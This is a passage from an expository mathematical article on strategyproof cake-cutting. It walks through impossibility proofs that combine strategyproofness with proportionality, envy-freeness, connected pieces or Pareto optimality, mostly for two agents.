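$$\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)a\ge\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right),$$

so $a\ge\tfrac14$. Since *a* and *b* add up to at most 1/2, both equal 1/4. Agent 2 then needs everything that is left to reach her own share. Agent 1 gets $X_{11}$ and $X_{21}$, agent 2 gets $X_{12}$ and $X_{22}$, and each of these four parts has length 1/4.

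Agent 2 cares about little besides $X_2$, so he needs about half of it. Agent 1 could accept less than half of $X_2$ if she received from $X_1$ twice the length she gave up, but her total length would then exceed 1/2.

Cut-and-choose violates this limit. Suppose agent 1 cuts and agent 2 takes the right-hand piece when she is indifferent. In instances 1 and 2, the cut is at 1/2. In instance 3, where agent 1 values the right half twice as much as the left, the cut moves to 5/8, agent 2 takes the right-hand piece and agent 1 gets [0, 5/8]. If agent 1's true density is flat, she can therefore lengthen her piece from 1/2 to 5/8 by claiming to prefer the right half.

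Under the densities of instance 3, however, cut-and-choose gives a better allocation than the one *M* must choose. Agent 1 gets 3/8 in both, but agent 2 gets 3/8 under cut-and-choose and only (1 + ε)/4 under *M*. A strategyproof and proportional rule would therefore have to choose an allocation that is not Pareto optimal. If the theorem also required Pareto optimality, the proof could end here.

### Instances 4 and 5: the same allocations at new densities

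In Instance 4, agent 1 now has density 1 on $X_{11}$, 2ε on $X_{21}$ and ε on the rest. Agent 2 still has density ε on $X_1$ and 1 on $X_2$.

The length of agent 1's piece is again at most 1/2, since otherwise the agent 1 of instance 2 would gain by reporting this new density. If agent 1 reported the density of instance 3, she would get $X_{11}$ and $X_{21}$, which are worth

$$\frac14\cdot1+\frac14\cdot2\varepsilon=\frac14+\frac\varepsilon2$$

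to her. These are the two parts on which her density is highest, so no other piece of length at most 1/2 is worth as much. Honesty must therefore get her exactly $X_{11}$ and $X_{21}$. Agent 2 needs a value of (1 + ε)/4, which is just what $X_{12}$ and $X_{22}$ are worth to her together, so she gets both.

Proportionality alone would not require this. Agent 1 values the whole cake at 1/4 + ε, so half of it is worth 1/8 + ε/2 to her, and $X_{11}$ alone gives her more than that. She barely values $X_{21}$, whereas agent 2 values it at 1/4, almost half of agent 2's value for the whole cake. But strategyproofness requires *M* to give $X_{21}$ to agent 1, because if agent 2 got any of it, agent 1 would do better by reporting the density of instance 3.

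In instance 5, agent 1's density is flat again. Agent 2 now has density 1 − ε on $X_{11}$, ε on $X_{12}$ and 1 on all of $X_2$. Unlike in instance 2, she wants $X_{11}$ almost as much as $X_2$.

Agent 1 needs a length of 1/2, so agent 2 gets a length of at most 1/2. If agent 2 reported her density from instance 2, she would get $X_2$, which is worth 1/2 to her, so strategyproofness requires that her truthful report get her a piece worth at least as much. Her density is below 1 everywhere outside $X_2$, so no other piece of length at most 1/2 is worth that much. The rule therefore gives her $X_2$ and gives agent 1 all of $X_1$, including $X_{11}$, which agent 2 now values.

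### Instance 6: the contradiction

The last instance combines agent 1's density from instance 4 with agent 2's density from instance 5. The grid below arranges the six instances by what each agent reports. Only agent 1's report changes along a row, and only agent 2's report changes along a column, so each comparison between an honest report and a lie is between two instances in the same row or column.

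| | Agent 1: 1, 1, 1, 1 | Agent 1: ½, ½, 1, 1 | Agent 1: 1, ε, 2ε, ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: 1, 1, 1, 1** | Instance 1 | | |
| **Agent 2: ε, ε, 1, 1** | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 |
| **Agent 2: 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1** | Instance 5 | | Instance 6 |

In instance 6, agent 2 gets at most a length of (1 + ε)/4 from $X_2$. Her honest report in instance 4 gets her a value of (1 + ε)/4, and each unit of length in $X_2$ is worth 1 to her there. If *M* gave her more than a length of (1 + ε)/4 from $X_2$ in instance 6, she would gain in instance 4 by reporting her density from instance 6, which would violate strategyproofness.

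Instance 5 gives a lower bound on agent 1's value. If she reported a flat density in instance 6, she would get $X_1$, which is worth 1/4 + ε/4 by her true density. By strategyproofness, she must get at least that much when she reports truthfully.

Finally, agent 2 must get her proportional share. She values $X_{11}$ and $X_{12}$ together at 1/4 and $X_2$ at 1/2, so the whole cake is worth 3/4 to her and she needs at least 3/8.

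Now add up what agent 2 can get. At most 1/4 + ε/4 of her value comes from $X_2$, so at least 1/8 − ε/4 must come from $X_1$. Even if she gets all of $X_{12}$, it is worth only ε/4 to her. The remaining 1/8 − ε/2 must come from $X_{11}$, where her density is 1 − ε, so the length she takes from $X_{11}$ is at least

$$\frac{\tfrac18-\tfrac\varepsilon2}{1-\varepsilon}=\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{8-8\varepsilon}.$$

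Since $X_{11}$ has length 1/4, agent 1 gets at most a length of

$$\frac14-\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{8-8\varepsilon}=\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{8-8\varepsilon}$$

from it. Everything outside $X_{11}$ is worth ε to her in total. Even if we credit her with all of it, her value satisfies

$$V_1\le\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{8-8\varepsilon}+\varepsilon.$$

As ε shrinks, this upper bound approaches 1/8, while the value she must get, 1/4 + ε/4, approaches 1/4. For every positive ε up to 0.1, the upper bound is below the required value, so *M* cannot exist.

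With ε = 0.01, agent 2 needs 0.375 and can get at most 0.2525 from $X_2$ and 0.0025 from $X_{12}$. She needs the other 0.12 from $X_{11}$, which takes a length of about 0.121. That leaves agent 1 at most 0.129 of $X_{11}$, and the rest of the cake adds at most 0.01. Agent 1 therefore gets at most 0.139, although she could get 0.2525 by reporting a flat density.

Any two of the three conditions can hold together, as three possible allocations for instance 6 show:

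- If the rule gives $X_1$ to agent 1 and $X_2$ to agent 2, as in instance 5, both agents get what they need. But the agent 2 of instance 4 can now get all of $X_2$ by lying.
- If it keeps the allocation of instance 4, nobody gains from these lies, but agent 2 gets only 1/4 + ε/4, short of 3/8.
- If it gives each agent half of each of the four parts, agent 2 gets exactly 3/8, including a length of 1/4 from $X_2$. Agent 1 then gets only 1/8 + ε/2 and would do better to report a flat density.

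The impossibility holds even if the rule can discard cake. In the first five instances, the agents' claims take up the whole cake. In the sixth, the calculation uses only the fact that the two pieces do not overlap, so it still works if some cake is left unallocated.

### Why the densities must follow the rule's own cuts

From instance 2 on, the densities have their breakpoints where *M* cut the cake in earlier instances. $X_1$ and $X_2$ determine the densities of instance 2, and the further division in instance 3 determines the densities of the remaining instances. If a designer changes where the rule cuts in an early instance, the later densities change too.

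The fixed grid from the previous section is an example. With 600 cells, it always gives agent 1 the left half of each cell and agent 2 the right half. $X_1$ then consists of 600 short intervals, and agent 1's density in instance 3 is 1/2 on each left half and 1 on each right half. The grid still gives her $X_1$, which is worth 1/4 to her, but proportionality requires 3/8. A rule that divided each half-cell again in instance 3 would avoid this failure, but its new cuts would become the breakpoints for instance 4.

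A proof of the impossibility theorem cannot rely on a finite list of densities chosen in advance. For any such list, the designer could treat the intervals between all its breakpoints as fixed goods and give each agent half of every good. This rule is strategyproof, and it is proportional for every density on the list. Hartman and colleagues cite the theorem to show how a cake differs from goods fixed in advance.

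The situation changes if each agent must receive a single interval, because the designer can no longer give everyone a slice of every good. Bhattacharya and Khare (2026) study such rules in *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents*. An agent's *balanced cut* is the point at which she is indifferent between the left and the right piece. Bhattacharya and Khare show that when agents prefer every interval to any smaller interval inside it, a strategyproof, envy-free and Pareto optimal rule exists if and only if agents' possible balanced cuts take at most two values.

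Three step functions with balanced cuts at, for example, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 therefore rule out every such rule, and one can choose them without knowing the rule. If agents may receive several intervals, equal division of the goods works for the same three functions.

The density in instance 2 depends on where *M* cuts the cake in instance 1, so the proof may not apply when the agents' densities are restricted. If *M* divides the cake into thousands of short intervals in instance 1, the density in instance 2 needs thousands of breakpoints. A class with a minimum distance between breakpoints may not contain that density, so a fine grid can be nearly proportional for that class without contradicting the theorem. The proof also assumes that *M* allocates the same pieces, $X_1$ and $X_2$, whenever it receives the same reports. A randomised rule can allocate different pieces each time, so no single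 density matches all of them.

### Where more than two heights are needed

The proof must fail if agents can only want a part of the cake fully or not at all, because Chen and colleagues' rule is fair and strategyproof for these piecewise-uniform densities. Only Instances 1 and 2 would still be allowed under that restriction, with ε replaced by zero.

In instance 3, agent 1 has density 1/2 on $X_1$. If she wanted only $X_2$, the rule could satisfy her with half of $X_2$ and nothing from $X_1$. Then $X_{11}$ would be empty, and the remaining instances could not be built from it. If she valued $X_1$ and $X_2$ equally, instance 3 would be the same as instance 2.

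Agent 1's height of 2ε on $X_{21}$ must be positive but low. In instance 4, because it is positive, the rule gives her $X_{21}$, which limits agent 2 to about half of $X_2$. In instance 6, because it is low, $X_{21}$ barely compensates her for what she loses from $X_{11}$. If the height were zero, the rule could give agent 2 all of $X_2$ in instance 4, and there would be no limit on agent 2's share to carry over. If the height were 1, agent 1 could make up for half of $X_{11}$ with cake from $X_{21}$, and instance 6 would have a solution.

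Similarly, agent 2's height of 1 − ε on $X_{11}$ has to be high enough for proportionality to entitle her to part of $X_{11}$ in instance 6, but below 1 so that $X_2$ is strictly her best half in instance 5. If she valued $X_{11}$ as much as $X_2$, the rule could give her $X_{11}$ and half of $X_2$ in instance 5. Agent 1 might then not get $X_{11}$ by reporting a flat density.

Elsewhere, ε only ensures that the agents are hungry, meaning that they place positive value on every part of the cake. Bu and colleagues set ε to zero in those places to adapt the proof to densities with only a few permitted heights.

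### Three or more agents

The theorem excludes rules that accept any number of agents, since these must also work for two. It doesn't exclude a rule designed for exactly three agents, or for some larger fixed number. Bu and colleagues conjecture that no strategyproof and proportional rule exists for any fixed *n* ≥ 2, but they prove this only for *n* = 2.

The two-agent impossibility result can't be extended to *n* agents by the common method of adding *n* − 2 dummy agents. In that method, each dummy values only an interval of her own that neither of the first two agents wants, so the original conflict between those two remains. Bu and colleagues explain that this fails here because proportionality among *n* agents guarantees each of the first two only 1/*n* of her value instead of half, and the rule can give the rest of the cake those two want to the dummies, even though the dummies don't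 value it.

Suppose there are three agents, where agents 1 and 2 have the same flat density on one part of the cake and agent 3 wants only the other part. The rule can give agents 1 and 2 a third of their part each, and give agent 3 the remaining third and all of her own part. This allocation is proportional and even envy-free. But when we remove agent 3 and her part of the cake, agents 1 and 2 have only a third each, so Instance 1 no longer guarantees the equal halves that the first step of the proof needs.

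Replacing the dummy with a third agent who has a flat density over the whole cake creates a different problem, because a change in one agent's report can rearrange what the other two receive. If all three agents have flat densities, they must get pieces $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ of length exactly 1/3 each. If agent 2 then wants almost nothing but $X_2$, she still gets exactly that piece, by the argument of instance 2. Agents 1 and 3 each need a length of 1/3 from what is left, but the rule can divide $X_1$ and $X_3$ between them in a new way. This cannot happen with two agents, because one agent's piece determines the other's.

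An impossibility result for three agents might follow from ruling out weaker guarantees for two. If a strategyproof and proportional rule for three agents exists, fixing agent 3's report and discarding her share gives a strategyproof rule for two agents. This rule guarantees each of them a third of her value, so it is 2/3-proportional. Proving that no such two-agent rule exists would therefore rule out the three-agent rule. For *n* agents, the same reduction gives a 2/*n*-proportional rule for two. The bound of 0.974 is much too high for this purpose, since the reduction from three agents only guarantees a 2/3-proportional rule.

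As of December 2026, the question appears to be open for any fixed number of agents above two. Tao, who proved the impossibility, still cites it as a result for two agents in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026). Bhattacharya and Khare also leave open whether their theorem about single intervals extends beyond two agents.

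## Approximate proportionality, connected pieces and position

Bu and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule for two agents is 0.974031-proportional, even if both agents are hungry and the rule may discard cake. So no such rule can guarantee each agent 48.71% of the cake's value to her. Lower guarantees, such as 45% or 5%, may still be possible, unless each agent must receive a single interval.

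### How the errors grow through the six instances

The proof reuses the six instances from the proof for exact proportionality. Let τ = 1 − α be the shortfall from full proportionality. In instance 1, where both densities are flat, each agent now gets a length of at least (1 − τ)/2 instead of exactly 1/2. $X_2$ is again agent 2's piece, and $X_1$ is now the rest of the cake, including any part the rule discards.

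Agent 2 still gets exactly $X_2$ in instances 2 and 5. If her piece were longer than $X_2$, agent 2 of instance 1 would gain by lying. If it were worth less to her than $X_2$, she would gain by reporting a flat density. The errors arise where the proof relies on proportionality, and they carry over to later instances.

The table leaves out terms in τ² and the small height ε, but the last column takes the τ² terms into account.

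| Instance | With exact proportionality | With shortfall τ | With τ = 0.025969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $X_1$ and $X_2$ have length 1/2 | Between 1/2 − τ/2 and 1/2 + τ/2 | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| 3 | $X_{11}$ has length 1/4 | At least 1/4 − 7τ/2 | 0.159 |
| 3 | $X_{21}$ has length 1/4 | At least 1/4 − τ | 0.224 |
| 4 | Agent 2 gets 1/4 from $X_2$ | At most 1/4 + 3τ/2 | 0.289 |
| 5 | Agent 1 gets all of $X_{11}$ | All but τ | All but 0.026 |
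| 6 | Agent 2 can get 1/4 | At most 1/4 + 5τ/2 | 0.315 |
| 6 | Agent 2 needs 3/8 | At least 3/8 − 19τ/8 | 0.315 |

With exact proportionality, agent 2 falls short by 1/8 in instance 6. Each unit of τ raises what she can get by 5/2 and lowers what she needs by 19/8, so the contradiction disappears when τ reaches about 1/39. The τ² terms raise this threshold to 0.025969, which gives 0.974031.

Bu and colleagues also change two of agent 1's densities. In instance 3, her density on $X_1$ is 1/3 instead of 1/2, which reduces the possible error in $X_{21}$ from 3τ/2 to τ. In instances 4 and 6, her density on $X_{21}$ is √ε instead of 2ε. With a density of 2ε, she could make up for losing part of $X_{21}$ with cake of density ε from elsewhere, because the lengths are no longer exact. All that other cake is worth at most ε to her, so when her density on $X_{21}$ is √ε, it can make up for losing a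 length of at most √ε there.

The same method can improve the constant 0.974031, because the calculation takes the worst case for each length separately. For example, it allows $X_1$ and $X_2$ to both be shorter than 1/2, although together they make up the whole cake. If we account for how the lengths depend on each other, the same instances exclude α = 0.93. This last result comes from a direct calculation, not a published theorem.

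In the least favourable case for α = 0.93, $X_2$ has length 0.465, and agent 2 needs 0.216 of it in instance 3. That leaves at most 0.249 of $X_2$ for agent 1, so agent 1 needs at least 0.151 from $X_1$. In instance 6, agent 2 can then get at most 0.2162 from $X_2$ and 0.07 from $X_{11}$, a total of 0.2862, which is less than the 0.2865 she needs.

### What is unknown below this bound

Bu and colleagues ask whether any α > 0 is attainable. They also ask whether any strategyproof rule meets the weaker requirement of always giving every agent a piece that is worth something to her. As of December 2026, neither question appears to have been answered.

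If all agents are hungry, giving each a fixed piece of length 1/*n* meets the weaker demand. It does not guarantee any particular fraction of an agent's value, because she may put almost all her value on someone else's piece.

If agents need not be hungry, the known strategyproof rules can leave an agent with zero value. This is clear when one agent gets the whole cake or the division is fixed in advance, but it can also happen when agents vote between two fixed allocations. Suppose agent 1 gets the left half and agent 2 the right half, unless both vote to swap. If both value only the right half, agent 2 votes against swapping and agent 1 gets a piece it values at zero.

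Adding more allocations to the vote does not solve the problem. If a rule can produce only finitely many allocations, they have finitely many cut points in total, so some interval *T* contains none of them. If two agents want only *T*, every allocation leaves at least one of them with nothing. If the agents are hungry but put almost all their value on *T*, at least one of them gets almost nothing, so the rule is not α-proportional for any α > 0.

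The rule cannot ignore any agent's report either. If agent 1 picks her favourite piece from a long menu and agent 2 gets the rest, neither can gain by lying, but agent 2 gets nothing she values if she wants only the piece that agent 1 picks. A rule that always gives everyone something they value must therefore have infinitely many possible allocations and use every agent's report.

Any strategyproof and proportional rule for *n* agents yields a strategyproof, 2/*n*-proportional rule for two. A proof that no strategyproof rule for two agents is α-proportional for any α > 0 would therefore rule out strategyproof and proportional rules for every fixed number of agents.

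### Connected pieces

The question about α has been answered for the case where every agent must receive a single interval. The table compares the theorem above with three other theorems that place an extra condition on the rule.

| Extra condition | Fairness excluded | Number of agents | Cake the rule may discard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | α-proportionality for α ≥ 0.974031 | 2 | Any | Bu and colleagues |
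| Connected pieces | α-proportionality for every α > 0 | Every *n* ≥ 2 | Only cake nobody wants | Menon and Larson |
| Connected pieces | Envy-freeness | Every *n* ≥ 2 | Only cake nobody wants | Bei and colleagues |
| Ignores position | Envy-freeness | 2 | Only cake nobody wants | Bei and colleagues |

Menon and Larson's theorem applies to a guarantee of 1/*n* − ε for any ε below 1/*n*, so it covers every α > 0. With four agents, for example, it rules out guaranteeing each agent even 1% of their total value (α = 0.04).

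#### The proof for two agents

Suppose a strategyproof rule with connected pieces guarantees each of two hungry agents a share β = α/2 of her value. Since both want all the cake, the rule makes one cut and gives each agent one side. The proof below uses three profiles, with slightly simpler densities than Menon and Larson's. Every agent values the whole cake at 1, and *d* = β/2.

| Profile | Agent 1's values | Agent 2's values | Result |
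|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flat density | Flat density | Agent 1 gets the left piece, with the cut at *c* |
| 2 | 1 − β on [0, *d*], β on [*d*, 1] | Flat density | Agent 1 gets the left piece, with the cut at *c* or further right |
| 3 | As in profile 2 | β/2 on [0, *d*], 1 − β on [*d*, *c*], β/2 on [*c*, 1] | Agent 1 gets the left piece, with the cut to the left of *c* |

In profile 1, we can name the agents so that agent 1 gets the left piece. This piece has length at least β, so *c* lies to the right of *d*.

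In profile 2, agent 2 needs a length of at least β. If she got the left piece, it would include all of [0, *d*] and more, leaving agent 1 with a value below β. Agent 1 must therefore get the left piece. She could get [0, *c*] by reporting a flat density, so an honest report must get her at least that much.

In profile 3, agent 2 values [0, *d*] at only β/2. If she got the left piece, it would have to extend past *d*, which would again leave agent 1 with less than β. Agent 2 must therefore get the right piece. The interval [*c*, 1] is also worth only β/2 to her, so her piece must start left of *c*.

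In profile 2, agent 2's density is flat, so she wants the longest piece possible. She gets at most [*c*, 1] if she reports truthfully and a longer piece if she reports the density from profile 3, so the rule is not strategyproof.

Menon and Larson use the same approach to prove that under any exactly proportional rule with connected pieces, an agent can sometimes gain arbitrarily close to 1/2 of the cake's value by lying. No lie can gain more than 1/2, since an honest agent always gets at least 1/2. The cutter who raised her value from 0.5 to 0.99 under cut-and-choose was therefore close to the worst case, and no other proportional rule with connected pieces guarantees a lower limit on the gain from lying.

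For α = 0.98, we can choose the densities before seeing the rule. One is flat. Another has height 2 on the first quarter of the cake and 2/3 on the rest. The third has heights 1 and 2 on the first two quarters and 1/2 on the right half. Each has at most two breakpoints, and their heights differ by a factor of at most four. The fixed grid with 600 cells is strategyproof and 0.98-proportional for all such densities, but it gives each agent hundreds of slices. The impossibility for these densities therefore comes from requiring each agent's piece to be a single interval.

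#### Three or more agents

Menon and Larson extend the argument by adding *n* − 2 agents who all want the same short interval near the left end of the cake. Agents 1 and 2 start with flat densities. If either came before one of the added agents, her piece would leave that agent too little. The added agents must therefore get the leftmost pieces. Suppose agent 2 gets the last piece.

Next, suppose agent 1 wants only the piece she has just received. Strategyproofness requires the rule to give her all of it, and agent 2 still gets only what lies to its right. Finally, suppose agent 2 wants mainly the right-hand end of agent 1's piece. The rule must then move the cut between them to the left to give agent 2 a sufficient share. An agent 2 with a flat density could therefore gain by claiming this preference. Unlike the proof for two agents, this one uses agents who are not hungry.

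#### Exact envy-freeness

The impossibility theorem of Bhattacharya and Khare for strategyproof, envy-free and Pareto optimal rules has a short proof. Take three densities with balanced cuts (halving points) at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Under an envy-free and Pareto optimal rule with connected pieces, the agent with the earlier balanced cut gets the left piece, and the rule cuts somewhere between the two balanced cuts, or exactly at them if they coincide. The proof then proceeds as follows:

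- If both balanced cuts are at 1/2, the rule cuts there. Suppose agent 1 gets the left piece.
- If agent 1's balanced cut is at 1/4 and agent 2's at 1/2, the rule must still cut at 1/2. With any earlier cut, agent 1 would gain by reporting 1/2.
- If both are at 1/4, agent 2 must get the left piece. Otherwise, agent 2 in the previous case could report 1/4 and get [1/4, 1] instead of [1/2, 1].
- If agent 1's is at 3/4 and agent 2's at 1/4, agent 1 gets the right piece. She could get [1/4, 1] by reporting 1/4, so the rule must cut at 1/4. But agent 2 could then report 1/2 and get at least [0, 1/2] instead of [0, 1/4].

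Bei and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule with connected pieces is envy-free for any *n* ≥ 2. Menon and Larson's theorem also implies this, because such a rule would be proportional, but the proof by Bei and colleagues is different and needs only one lie.

Suppose two agents divide the cake [0, 9]. Agent 1 wants [1, 2 + ε] and [5, 6], and agent 2 wants [3, 4] and [7 − ε, 8]. Each has density 1 on the parts she wants and 0 elsewhere, so she values the whole cake at 2 + ε. The parts they want alternate along the cake, so if each agent gets a connected piece, at least one of them values her piece at no more than 1 + ε.

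Suppose agent 1 gets little. She can falsely claim that she also wants [8, 9], with density 2. Her reported value for the whole cake is then 4 + ε, so she needs a piece worth at least 2 + ε/2. By her report, [8, 9] is worth only 2, and extending her piece from there to [5, 6] would take all of [7 − ε, 8], which holds more than half of agent 2's value. The rule must therefore give her almost all of [1, 6], including most of both parts she really wants. Her true value rises from at most 1 + ε to at least 2 + ε/2. If agent 2 gets little instead, she can make the mirror-image false claim about [0, 1].

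### Rules that ignore position

Bei and colleagues also consider rules that may give an agent many intervals but must ignore where each part of the cake lies. Two parts are of the same kind if each agent's valuation has the same height on both. A rule is *position-oblivious* if the total length of each kind alone determines how much of each kind every agent gets. The equal-split rule is position-oblivious because it always gives each agent 1/*n* of every kind.

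Bei and colleagues prove that, for two agents, no rule can be strategyproof, envy-free and position-oblivious if it must allocate all the cake that somebody wants. The later theorem by Bu and colleagues implies this result without assuming position-obliviousness. The earlier proof shows how ignoring position makes it easier to transfer conclusions from one profile to another.

It begins with two separate regions of equal length, $I_1$ and $I_2$. If agent 1 wants both equally and agent 2 wants only $I_2$, the rule must give agent 2 all of $I_2$. To see why, suppose that both agents want both regions equally. Each gets half, and *B* is agent 2's half. If agent 2 wanted only *B*, she could still get it by claiming to want both regions, so a strategyproof rule must give her all of *B* when she reports honestly. Since *B* and $I_2$ have the same length, a position-oblivious rule must also give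 her all of $I_2$ when that is all she wants.

Now suppose agent 1 wants only the first third of the cake. Agent 2 has density 1 there and a small density ε elsewhere. Agent 1 needs half of the first third, so agent 2 gets a length of at most 1/6 from it. Agent 2 values the whole cake at 1/3 + 2ε/3. To get half of that, she needs a length of at least 1/3 from the rest of the cake. Let *I* be a part of length 1/3 that she receives from the rest. Even if she gets all of the rest, she still needs a length of at least 1/6 − ε/3 from the first third.

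Finally, suppose agent 2 wants the first third and *I* equally, and nothing else. By the result about two regions, with the agents' roles exchanged, agent 1 gets the whole first third, so agent 2 gets a value of at most 1/3 if she reports honestly. If she instead reports the density with heights 1 and ε, she gets *I* and nearly half of the first third, worth at least 1/2 − ε/3 to her. With ε = 0.03, lying raises her value from at most 1/3 to at least 0.49.

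These proofs allow the rule to discard cake that nobody wants. *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* (Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong, 2018) proves that no strategyproof, envy-free rule that allocates the whole cake between two agents can always give connected pieces, even with piecewise-uniform densities. It also proves that no such rule can be position-oblivious, even under a weaker definition in which only the value each agent receives must be independent of position. Neither result holds if the rule may leave cake unallocated.

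## Strategyproofness with Pareto optimality or without waste

If agents may receive several intervals, a strategyproof rule for two agents might still offer a weak fairness guarantee, but it cannot do so if it must also be efficient. Economists proved a similar result for two people dividing fixed stocks of several goods before anyone studied strategyproof cake-cutting.

### Dictatorship with two agents

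In an exchange economy, people start with stocks of goods and a rule reallocates them. Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that, for a class of two-person exchange economies, no strategyproof and Pareto optimal rule always leaves both people at least as well off as they started. Lin Zhou strengthened this result in 1991 by proving that every strategyproof and Pareto optimal rule is *dictatorial*, meaning that the same person gets everything whatever the two report.

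Zhou's theorem is about people with strictly convex preferences, who like a mixture of two equally good bundles better than either bundle. People who divide a cake have no such taste for mixtures. Within an interval between pooled breakpoints, each extra unit of length adds the same value to an agent's piece, whatever else the piece contains. Economists call such preferences linear. Schummer (1997), in *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains*, showed that the conclusion still holds for them:

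*If two agents have linear preferences over several divisible goods, and each values every good, then every strategyproof and Pareto optimal rule is dictatorial.*

The theorem is remarkable because it holds for such a small class of preferences. A smaller class gives agents fewer lies to choose from, which should make strategyproofness easier to satisfy. Schummer's *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on restricted domains* also extends the result to many larger classes, including Zhou's.

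Aziz and Ye extend Schummer's theorem to cake cutting. For two hungry agents, the argument starts with densities that have no breakpoint except possibly at 1/2. The two halves of the cake are then two goods, and an agent's value depends only on how much of each she gets. A strategyproof and Pareto optimal cake-cutting rule keeps both properties when restricted to these densities. By Schummer's theorem, the same agent therefore gets both halves whichever of these densities the two report.

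The same argument works for any other fixed list of breakpoints. The dictator is the same agent for every list, because every list allows the profile in which both densities are flat. Any two step functions together have finitely many breakpoints, so every profile of hungry agents fits some list, and this agent gets the whole cake on all of them. The other agent gets nothing, so the rule is not α-proportional for any α > 0.

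#### More than two agents

Aziz and Ye state the dictatorship result for any number of agents, but Schummer proved it only for two, and it fails for three. The following rule for three hungry agents has no dictator. If agent 3 reports that she prefers the left half of the cake to the right half, agent 1 gets the whole cake, and otherwise agent 2 gets it. Agents 1 and 2 cannot influence the outcome, and agent 3 gets nothing whatever she reports, so no lie helps anyone. The allocation is Pareto optimal because any change would take cake from an agent who wants all of it.

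In this example, agent 3 can change what the others get without changing her own piece. A condition called non-bossiness rules this out. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014), in *Strategy-proofness and Pareto-efficiency in quasi-linear exchange economies*, prove a dictatorship theorem for any number of agents by adding non-bossiness and a mild continuity condition. The theorem assumes a particular kind of quasi-linear preferences, in which one good serves as money, so it does not cover cake-cutting.

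Aziz and Ye used the dictatorship result to conclude that no strategyproof and Pareto optimal rule is proportional. Their argument through dictatorship does not hold for every number of agents, but their conclusion does, because it follows from a theorem of Menon and Larson, described below, which replaces Pareto optimality with non-wastefulness.

### A proof with three instances

Bu and colleagues give a short proof for two agents that doesn't rely on Schummer's theorem and needs only very simple densities:

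*For any α > 0, no deterministic rule is strategyproof, Pareto optimal and α-proportional, even if every density is increasing and has at most one breakpoint.*

Here "increasing" means that the density never falls from left to right. Suppose such a rule exists. In instance 1, both agents have flat densities. The rule allocates the whole cake, so one agent gets the rightmost interval of the division, $X=[s,1]$. Call this agent 2, and let $Y=[0,s)$ be the rest of the cake. Agent 1's piece lies in $Y$, so $Y$ has length at least $\alpha/2$. The other two instances use $X$ and $Y$, and the table gives each density's height on $Y$, then on $X$.

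| Instance | Agent 1's heights | Agent 2's heights | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | A piece inside *Y* | The rest, including *X* |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | *Y* | *X* |
| 3 | ε, 1 | 0, 1 | *Y* and part of *X* | The rest of *X* |

In instance 2, agent 2 wants only *X*, so agent 1 must get all of *Y* by Pareto optimality. If agent 2 reported a flat density, she would get a piece that contains *X*, so she must also get all of *X* when she reports honestly. Agent 1 therefore gets exactly *Y*, which has length *s*.

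In instance 3, agent 1 also strongly prefers *X*. She still gets all of *Y*, because agent 2 doesn't want it, but *Y* is worth only ε*s* to her. The rule owes her a fraction α/2 of her value for the whole cake, and *Y* falls short of this if

$$\varepsilon s<\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(\varepsilon s+1-s),\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{\alpha(1-s)}{(2-\alpha)s}.$$

For such an ε, the rule must also give her part of *X*. Agent 1 of instance 2, who cares only about length, can then get more than *s* by reporting the density of instance 3, so the rule is not strategyproof.

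For example, suppose the rule cuts two flat cakes in the middle and guarantees each agent only 5% of her value, so *s* = 1/2 and α = 0.1. With ε = 0.05, *Y* is worth 0.025 to agent 1 in instance 3, and the whole cake is worth 0.525. The rule must therefore give her at least 0.02625, which is slightly more than *Y* is worth. The same argument works for a weaker guarantee if ε is smaller.

The proof for decreasing densities is the mirror image, starting from the leftmost interval. A strategyproof and envy-free rule exists for monotone densities if it need not be efficient, so the conflict here comes from requiring efficiency.

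Efficiency also makes this proof much shorter than the proof of the main theorem, because agent 1 gets everything agent 2 does not want. In the main theorem, agent 2 could receive cake she hardly valued, and the proof needed exact proportionality to determine where each part went.

Bu and colleagues remark that the proof needs only non-wastefulness. It uses Pareto optimality to ensure that the rule allocates the whole cake in instance 1 and gives *Y* to the only agent who wants it in the other two instances, and any non-wasteful rule does the same. The proof doesn't apply when all agents must be hungry, because instances 2 and 3 contain an agent who is not. Schummer's theorem does apply to hungry agents, but it requires full Pareto optimality.

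### Other theorems about rules without waste

Aziz and Ye proved the earliest theorem about non-wasteful rules, using a strict form of fairness. They were concerned that an agent may know which parts of the cake she likes better without knowing by exactly how much. An allocation satisfies *robust proportionality* if every agent would still have at least 1/*n* of her value under any other density that ranks the parts she wants in the same order and gives zero to the same parts. *Robust envy-freeness* requires that no agent would envy another under any such density.

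An allocation is robustly proportional exactly when, for every height *c* > 0, each agent's piece contains at least 1/*n* of the length of the part of the cake where her density is at least *c*. If her piece contained less, a density that was high on that part and almost zero elsewhere would keep the same order but leave her below her fair share. Conversely, every step function is a sum of flat layers, each covering one of these parts, so an agent who has at least 1/*n* of every layer has at least 1/*n* of the total.

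The agent from the earlier example has density 2 on the first quarter of the cake, 1 on the middle half and 0 on the last quarter. With two agents, she needs at least half of the first quarter and a total length of at least 3/8 from the first three quarters. The left half of the cake meets both requirements. The middle half is proportional, since it is worth half the cake to her, but it fails the first requirement because it contains none of the first quarter.

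Aziz and Ye proved that no rule is strategyproof, non-wasteful and robustly proportional. Bei and colleagues and Menon and Larson then replaced robust proportionality with weaker fairness conditions, which makes the impossibility stronger. Their two proofs use nearly the same profiles. Menon and Larson's works for any number of agents:

1. Agents 1 and 2 value a region *R* uniformly and want nothing else. The other agents, if there are any, want only the rest of the cake. A non-wasteful rule must divide all of *R* between agents 1 and 2, into pieces $A_1$ and $A_2$.
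2. Agent 1 now wants only $A_1$. She could still get it by claiming to want all of *R*, so strategyproofness gives her the whole of $A_1$. Agent 2 gets $A_2$.
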